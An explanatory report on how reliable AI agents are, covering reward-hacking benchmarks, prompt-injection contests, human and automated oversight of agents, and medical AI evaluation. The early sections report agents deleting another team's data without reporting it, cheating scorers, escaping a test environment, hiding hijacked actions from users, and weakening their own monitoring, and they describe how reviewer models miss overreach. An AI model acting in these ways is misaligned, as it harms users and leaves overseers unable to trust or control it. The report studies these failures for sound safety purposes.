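Some failures look like success because the agent satisfies whatever measures its work without doing the work as intended. This is called reward hacking. Gray Swan tests for it with 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several software teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

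| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The table shows nine of the 20 models tested. The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences in the table mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large for a margin of that size to explain. Newer releases tend to do better than older ones from the same company. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

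The percentages apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent that files newsletters may rarely encounter a situation that rewards a shortcut. But cheating also occurs in other organizations' tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its own capability evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

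Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On new problems with no shared work in view, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

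The results on rejected cheats are the most awkward for oversight, because a supervisor who marks a bad action as rejected but leaves it in a log that other agents read may be teaching it to them. Deleting the action from the shared log seems safer, but human reviewers would then need a separate copy.

### Hostile instructions in emails and web pages

Developers have made it very rare for direct attacks through the chat window to succeed. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in content, still succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's August figures for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. According to Cross, OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol showed failure rates of about 0.01% and 2.87%. If the two sets of tests are comparable, the newer model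 cut indirect failures by about a quarter.

In a somewhat older public contest, described in Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, including email assistants and shopping bots. They could not address the agents directly, so they had to plant instructions in material the agents would read. An attempt counted only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from its user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, and no model resisted them all. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are more worrying than their size suggests, because the agent hid what it had done and a user who read its summary would find nothing wrong.

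An attacker can also send more than one email, so the overall risk can be well above the 3% rate per attempt. If each attempt has a 2.87% chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one in 15 will succeed about 35% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording will probably resist a near copy, but a skilled attacker learns from each failure, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

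Repeated attempts against a weaker model almost always succeed eventually. Faisal reports a success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That figure is probably the chance that at least one of the 15 attempts succeeds, which would correspond to about 17% per attempt.

The models that cheat least are not always the best at resisting hostile text. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect injection in Gray Swan's tests, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheated less. A company choosing a model to manage an inbox would need to consider both results, but might reasonably give more weight to injection because anyone with the address can send it email.

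### Reports from users and disclosure by developers

Neither benchmarks nor the available records of real failures show how often agents fail in actual use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI model sorted them by type and severity. It labelled 43% as "overeagerness", 622 (17%) as destructive actions and 217 (6%) as reward hacking. It rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor, and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

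These reports are unverified, and we don't know how many tasks the same agents completed without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. People also rarely post about minor errors, such as a misfiled newsletter, and many of the reports come from sites popular with programmers. Still, many of the complaints are about agents doing more than users wanted, which a benchmark would miss if it checked only whether the task was completed.

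Developers could supply better numbers, but few publish them. The AI Agent Index found that nine of its 30 products reported results on capability benchmarks, often without matching information on safety. Only half of the developers had published a framework for AI safety. The researchers used public information and correspondence with the companies. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports their conclusion that safety disclosure is "dangerously lagging". A developer may still have safeguards it hasn't documented, as the Index notes of the Chinese products, only one in five of which had a documented safety framework. Some developers may also have published more since the survey, which describes the market on 31 December 2025, according to Staufer, Feng and colleagues in *Further Details*.

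According to the Index, customers of business software platforms set up agents step by step, at levels 1 or 2 on a five-level scale of autonomy. Once deployed, the same agents often run at levels 3 to 5, triggered by events such as an incoming message, with no person involved. This change bears on any published failure rate, and it means that a customer who watched the agent closely during set-up saw it under conditions that no longer hold.

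Independent tests such as Gray Swan's supply some of the missing data, but they mostly measure models rather than finished products. A firm that wants to know how often its own inbox agent fails would have to run the agent many times on a copy of its mail, where it can't send or delete real messages.

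## Can a person supervise an agent that takes hundreds of steps?

A person can supervise an agent that takes hundreds of steps, but probably not by approving each one. In controlled experiments, people who reviewed an agent's actions one at a time let many harmful ones through, and in the largest experiment they did worse as the number of requests grew. Limits on what the agent can do and software that checks its actions can prevent or catch many of the harmful actions that people miss, though both let some through.

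### Why approving every action breaks down

Suppose an inbox agent takes 200 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Its owner has to approve every action and catches 70% of the errors.

errors left per day = actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 200 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.6

About four errors a week get through, which may be tolerable if most are misfiled newsletters. But this figure holds only if the owner reads the two-hundredth request as carefully as the first. If the owner gives the agent twice as much work and the catch rate halves to 35%, about 18 errors a week get through, more than four times as many.

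Real catch rates can be far below 70%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the inbox owner caught 17% of errors in the first 50 requests and 5% in the other 150, they would miss about 1.8 of the day's two errors.

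The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own mail. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with automated review. Still, a careful reader would have to do much better than the testers to reach 70%.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is only weak evidence of careless review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were bad. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they do read some requests.

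Many people approve an agent's actions without reading the prompts so they can get on with their work. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time, so a long run of approvals doesn't show that they trust the agent. In *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The agent can then take every later action of the same type without their approval.

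Even an attentive reviewer can miss harm that no single request reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

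Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
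| The same facts, with a summary of the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance. Better decisions also took longer. At 33 seconds each, 200 approvals a day would take the inbox owner almost two hours.

### Do people catch mistakes in everyday tasks?

The experiment closest to household errands is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, less than the 70% in the example above, even though they had only 18 requests to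 read.

Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. But 12 also let it read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

People miss mistakes in finished work too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. When they missed one, they were highly confident in the result 79% of the time. They caught 12 of 24 faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing an obvious failure makes people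 more careful only briefly.

A clearer record of what an agent did may not make it much easier to supervise. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent's log listed three items added to a pizza order, but the basket held only two, and the participant believed the log. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. It also made them more confident when they missed an error.

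### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

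Anthropic interprets this as a move from approval to active monitoring. That is plausible, but a count of interruptions doesn't show that people step in at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls by agents its customers had built on its models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks, at 67% of calls in the most complex compared with 87% in the simplest.

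These figures come from one provider, and Claude, an AI model, assigned the labels. Staff who checked its work found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic could judge these calls only one at a time, so it would miss a case like the invoice file. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent, so the study provides little evidence about household errands. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, up to April 2026, also covered only Claude Code.

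### Alternatives to approving every step

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. An agent that sorts newsletters, for example, might be able to label mail but not send it. This limits the damage if the agent misreads a request or a stranger's email hijacks it, even when nobody is paying attention. It can't stop an agent from misusing access it does need. Much of the evidence concerns convenience. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running Claude Code in a closed environment cut permission prompts by 84%, but this doesn't measure how much harm was prevented.

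**Spending and sending limits** block large payments and messages to unapproved recipients. A $50 cap would still have allowed both the $12 travel insurance and the $25 lounge pass that Yan's agent tried to buy without being asked. A list of approved recipients would not have stopped the invoice file, because the auditor was on the list.

People also find it hard to commit to limits in advance. Yan had 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to answer prompts for most decisions. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Li and colleagues found that people granted narrow permissions 3.5 times as often when the interface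 was designed to offer them.

**Approval only for irreversible actions** reduces the number of prompts, but how much depends on the work. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, which is Anthropic's figure, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would ask for approval once or twice. But Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so an inbox agent that sends 40 messages a day would ask at least 40 times. Its owner might have to limit approval to new recipients, attachments and payments. People should pay more attention to each prompt when there are fewer of them, although a third of the people asked to approve every action in Yan's study still allowed the permanent deletion. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

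**Delays and undo** let the agent proceed while its mistakes can still be reversed for a time. A mail program could hold each message for ten minutes or keep deleted mail for a month. This helps only if the owner notices the error in time. Someone who checks the inbox in the evening will miss a ten-minute window. Yan recommends a short countdown for reversible actions but did not test one.

**Agents that stop to ask** can catch misunderstandings before they cause harm. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops itself more often than people interrupt it. But an agent won't ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise, and in the Princeton tests most models' confidence was a poor guide to which tasks they had got wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong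 moments.

**A second model that reviews actions** is not affected by fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the review, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then decides whether to block it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person.

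In an early test, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In the experiment with paid testers, automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

Other tests are much less favourable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) replayed recorded actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The reviewers missed 67% of them in Claude Code, 92% in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. The gap probably arises because a clearly dangerous command looks wrong by itself, whereas deleting an ordinary file is wrong only if the user didn't want it deleted. When the reviewers were also told explicitly what the user had authorised, they missed 8%, 20–26% and 20% respectively, and blocked fewer legitimate actions.

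A reviewing model also achieves little if it refers doubtful actions to a person who approves them anyway. In another of Yan's groups, a model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Reviewers need protection from the agents they check, too. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

**Logs** can reveal patterns that no single action shows, but only after the fact, and people read them poorly, as the pizza order showed. Software may make better use of them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files came from which sources. It detected 89% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it cut one agent's harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

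### Should a person's approval be compulsory?

Anthropic opposes laws that would require approval of every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The experiments support its objection to universal approval, but the case for relying on intervention is weaker because much of the evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Other actions, such as sending an email, can't be tested this way. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without stopping.

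The case for compulsory approval is strongest for a small set of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents. The table gives examples of these principles applied to an inbox agent.

| Principle | Problem it addresses | Example for an inbox agent |
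|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Access beyond what the task needs | It can label mail but not send it |
| Traceable identity | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or for whom | Each message carries the agent's identifier |
| Auditability | No record to investigate | A log that the agent can't alter |
| Validated deployment | Unknown ways of failing | A trial on a copy of the mailbox |
| Adversarial resilience | Attacks through tools, suppliers or other agents | Tests with hostile emails |
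| Multi-agent stability | Errors that spread between agents | A cap on exchanges with other automated assistants |
| Runtime assurance | Behaviour that drifts during a task | An automatic pause if deletions surge |
| Interruptibility | No way to stop or reverse an action | A stop button that works independently of the agent |
| Legibility | Decisions that people can't follow | A readable record of how it chose a meeting time |
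| Human oversight | High-stakes actions without review | Approval before a large payment |

Only the last principle calls for a person to approve actions, and only those that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. The reasoning for this is sound, because interrupting an agent does little good once it has wired money to a fraudster. A company that sells agents also gains from removing approval prompts, while its customers bear much of the harm from a mistake. The companion report describes its findings as exploratory, though, and broad agreement among experts doesn't show that the practices work.

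Anthropic's position is closer to this than it first appears, since it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The remaining dispute is whether the law should require such review. The evidence favours a narrow requirement, provided someone checks whether the reviewers are paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can start approving by reflex long before any visible failure. A deployer could test for this by occasionally planting a bad request, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many reviewers refuse it.

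## Does building AI for one field, such as medicine, make it more reliable?

Building AI for one field makes its errors easier to measure, but it doesn't always make them rarer. In medicine, specialised tools beat general models in some comparisons from 2025 and 2026 and lost in others. A tool's error rates can also change greatly when a hospital with different patients starts using it.

### How developers specialise a model

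A developer can specialise a general language model for medicine by training it further on medical text, which is called fine-tuning. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) gives Google's Med-PaLM 2 and the open-source MedAlpaca as examples. A developer can also build a much smaller model for a single prediction, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

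In retrieval, software searches vetted sources, such as guidelines and journal articles, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The answer can cite those passages, so a doctor can check them. Because retrieval leaves the model unchanged, the developer can add a new guideline without retraining it.

A general model can also become a specialised product through its instructions and a restricted output. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, took this approach with AI Consult. The prompt gives GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, a summary of clinical guidelines and example responses. As a clinician fills in the patient's record, the model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, or red for a safety problem that the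 clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Reviewers can count how many red alerts were right, which is much harder with free conversation.

A medical product also has an intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients for which a regulator has approved it. Driving systems have a similar limit, the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather and speeds they were designed for. A medical product's software doesn't necessarily enforce its intended use, so users may have to stay within it themselves.

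Specialisation should make AI more reliable because a narrow task limits the inputs and often has known right answers to test against. For a diagnostic tool, testers can measure sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. An inbox agent told to "deal with my routine mail" cannot be tested this way because nobody has a list of right answers for that task.

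### Do specialised tools beat general models?

The largest comparison using doctors' own questions favoured the specialised tool. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, tested OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions with references, against three general models. They used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each system won minus the percentage it lost.

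| System | Accuracy | Usefulness for care |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time, GPT-5.5 more accurate 15% of the time, and the two equal the other 40%. Doctors also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 tended to write the shorter answer, so its low score may partly reflect brevity.

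OpenEvidence ran the survey, although Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company and did the analysis without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 149 completed the evaluation. Doctors who already had OpenEvidence accounts favoured it more strongly, but those without accounts also preferred it.

A study from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had reached the opposite result earlier that month. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that Eric Oermann and colleagues compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on two public benchmarks and on 100 real clinical questions, which 12 doctors helped to rate. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and arguing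 that the benchmark questions could have been in the general models' training data. Oermann stands by the results.

The two studies may disagree largely because their questions came from different sources. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team took its real questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system. Each type of tool therefore did better on questions that doctors had chosen to send to that type. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors do the same, both studies could be right about the questions they used.

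This can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench, a public benchmark, and still disagreed. AI models graded the answers in the NYU study, while doctors graded them in the other. When Feng and colleagues tried AI judges, GPT-5.5 noticeably favoured its own answers. But the AI judges generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, so the choice of judge doesn't fully explain the disagreement either.

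Fine-tuned medical models have a weaker record. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models and found that general ones consistently did better, although the medical ones performed well for their size. On questions about HIV care, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that only one medical model, MedGemma-27B, often ranked near the top. According to the paper, this doesn't prove fine-tuning useless, because the medical models also differed from the general ones in age and size. A fairer test would compare a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning.

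Specialised models do best when the test closely matches what their developers built them for. Experts gave *GastroGPT*, a model customised for gastroenterology, an average score of 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases in that field, while the general models averaged between 5.6 and 7.8. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) similarly found that specialist models often outperformed general ones on the types of medical image they had been trained on. They did poorly on rarer types, for which the paper describes general models as a viable alternative.

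Specialisation can also require much more computation and time for a small gain in accuracy. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agents built around general models were modestly more accurate than the models alone, but in some settings processed more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long.

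Specialised and general AI can be combined, so the choice between them is less stark in practice than these comparisons suggest. AI Consult is a specialised product that runs on a general model, and its developers can replace that model with a better one. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a system in which specialist models handle narrow tasks, a general model combines their results, and a clinician decides uncertain or high-stakes cases. The general models in the June comparisons already have stronger successors, so the rankings may have changed. But better general models also improve the specialised products built on them.

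### Do high test scores lead to better care?

Most of these comparisons measure the quality of answers, not the health of patients. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% on MedQA, a benchmark based on US medical licensing exams, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. But *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a test of 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data, in which even the strongest models were unreliable on work resembling routine documentation.

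The person using the model can matter even more. In a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors, tried to identify the condition and chose what to do next. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the results.

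| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

In a University of Oxford study, people who used chatbots did no better than the control group. The university's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) says participants often didn't know what information to give and struggled to separate good advice from bad when an answer contained both. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* describes two participants who reported the symptoms of a bleed on the brain. The chatbot correctly advised the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but advised the one who wrote of a "terrible" headache to lie down in a dark room.

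The models in this trial are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. Even so, the trial shows why tests without users can't replace tests with them.

Korom and colleagues tested AI Consult in real care by comparing 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where about half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14.

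These effects are large, but the reviewers judged care from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make the same care look better. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several members of the research team worked for Penda or OpenAI.

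A later trial in the same network measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI but was still compatible with no effect.

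The adjusted results suggest that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is unlikely, but the trial couldn't rule out a small one. Failures were rare in both groups and Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so there was little room to improve. Clinicians also fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed, which limited what the tool could achieve. The trial confirmed that AI Consult improved clinicians' notes and recorded treatment plans, and the researchers found no serious harm from it. They estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

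Neither study compared AI Consult with an ordinary chatbot, so they can't show how much its specialisation helped. Penda's experience with an earlier, narrower tool gives a hint. In 2019 and 2020 it introduced fixed decision trees for some common conditions, alongside other improvements, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. The trees worked very well for the conditions they covered, but Korom and colleagues report that they couldn't support the wide variety of cases clinicians saw each day.

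Trials that measure patient outcomes are rare, even for AI medical devices that regulators have cleared. One recent paper is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

### What happens when the patients change

A tool can keep the same sensitivity and specificity and still become much less useful in a new place. Suppose both are 90%, and two clinics each use the tool on 1,000 patients.

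| | Clinic where 10% have the disease | Clinic where 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 9 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| False alerts | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 50% | 8.3% |

The general formula, where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

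A doctor in the first clinic finds one real case for every two alerts. In the second clinic, the same software produces about 12 alerts for each real case, so a doctor there may reasonably start to ignore them.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change in real hospitals. The best-known case is a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a company that makes electronic health records. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, outside researchers published a test of the model on admitted patients. The model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites these figures as a reason to test the model in more hospitals.

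One likely problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the doctor may learn little from an alert based on the order. Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed this and other faults. Each hospital also trains the new model on data from its own past patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

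In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

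| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Specificity | Alerts that were right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 35 |

The second version of Epic's sepsis model was better than the first at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7–14% of the first version's alerts were correct. Local training may have helped, but Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis used to train it, so the study doesn't show how much each change contributed.

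Prevalence alone doesn't explain the differences between sites. MetroHealth had the least sepsis, yet its alerts were right more often than Michigan's because its specificity was much higher. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right. The sites also needed different thresholds. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases, and Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer.

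These figures still overstate the model's performance somewhat. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model gave advance warning in about 42% of all cases there rather than 60%. Results also depend on whether studies count patients or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies count results per patient, although the model makes a new prediction every few minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores above the threshold, only 2–4% were followed by sepsis within four hours.

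They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients and silence repeated alerts. In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used the first version of the model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Recalls and use outside the intended purpose

Recalls give a rough picture of how specialised devices fail once they are on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 109 of those recalls involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. That is roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, which doesn't require prospective testing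 on people.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as the type of manufacturer. This doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls, since a company that tests its device on patients may also be more careful in other ways. A recall also depends on someone noticing a fault, so a little-used device could have serious problems without ever being recalled.

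A follow-up study makes the link between clinical testing and recalls look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. Devices without a clinical study were recalled more often than those with one (7.8% against 2.6%), but the evidence for a link weakened once the researchers accounted for other device characteristics. Products that combined software with hardware were recalled far more often than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%), so some of these recalls may reflect faults in the hardware rather than in the AI.

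The most common type of problem, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was in how people used them, including not using the software as the manufacturer expected. These reports don't establish that misuse caused the recalls, but they suggest that specifying a device's intended use often fails to control how it is used in a clinic.

Staying within the intended use is also difficult when studies haven't shown which patients the device works for. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found clinical studies for only 13 of the 43 recalled devices. Two of those studies gave results by age group, and one gave them by sex. A hospital with mostly elderly patients could follow the approved instructions exactly and still not know the device's likely error rate for them.

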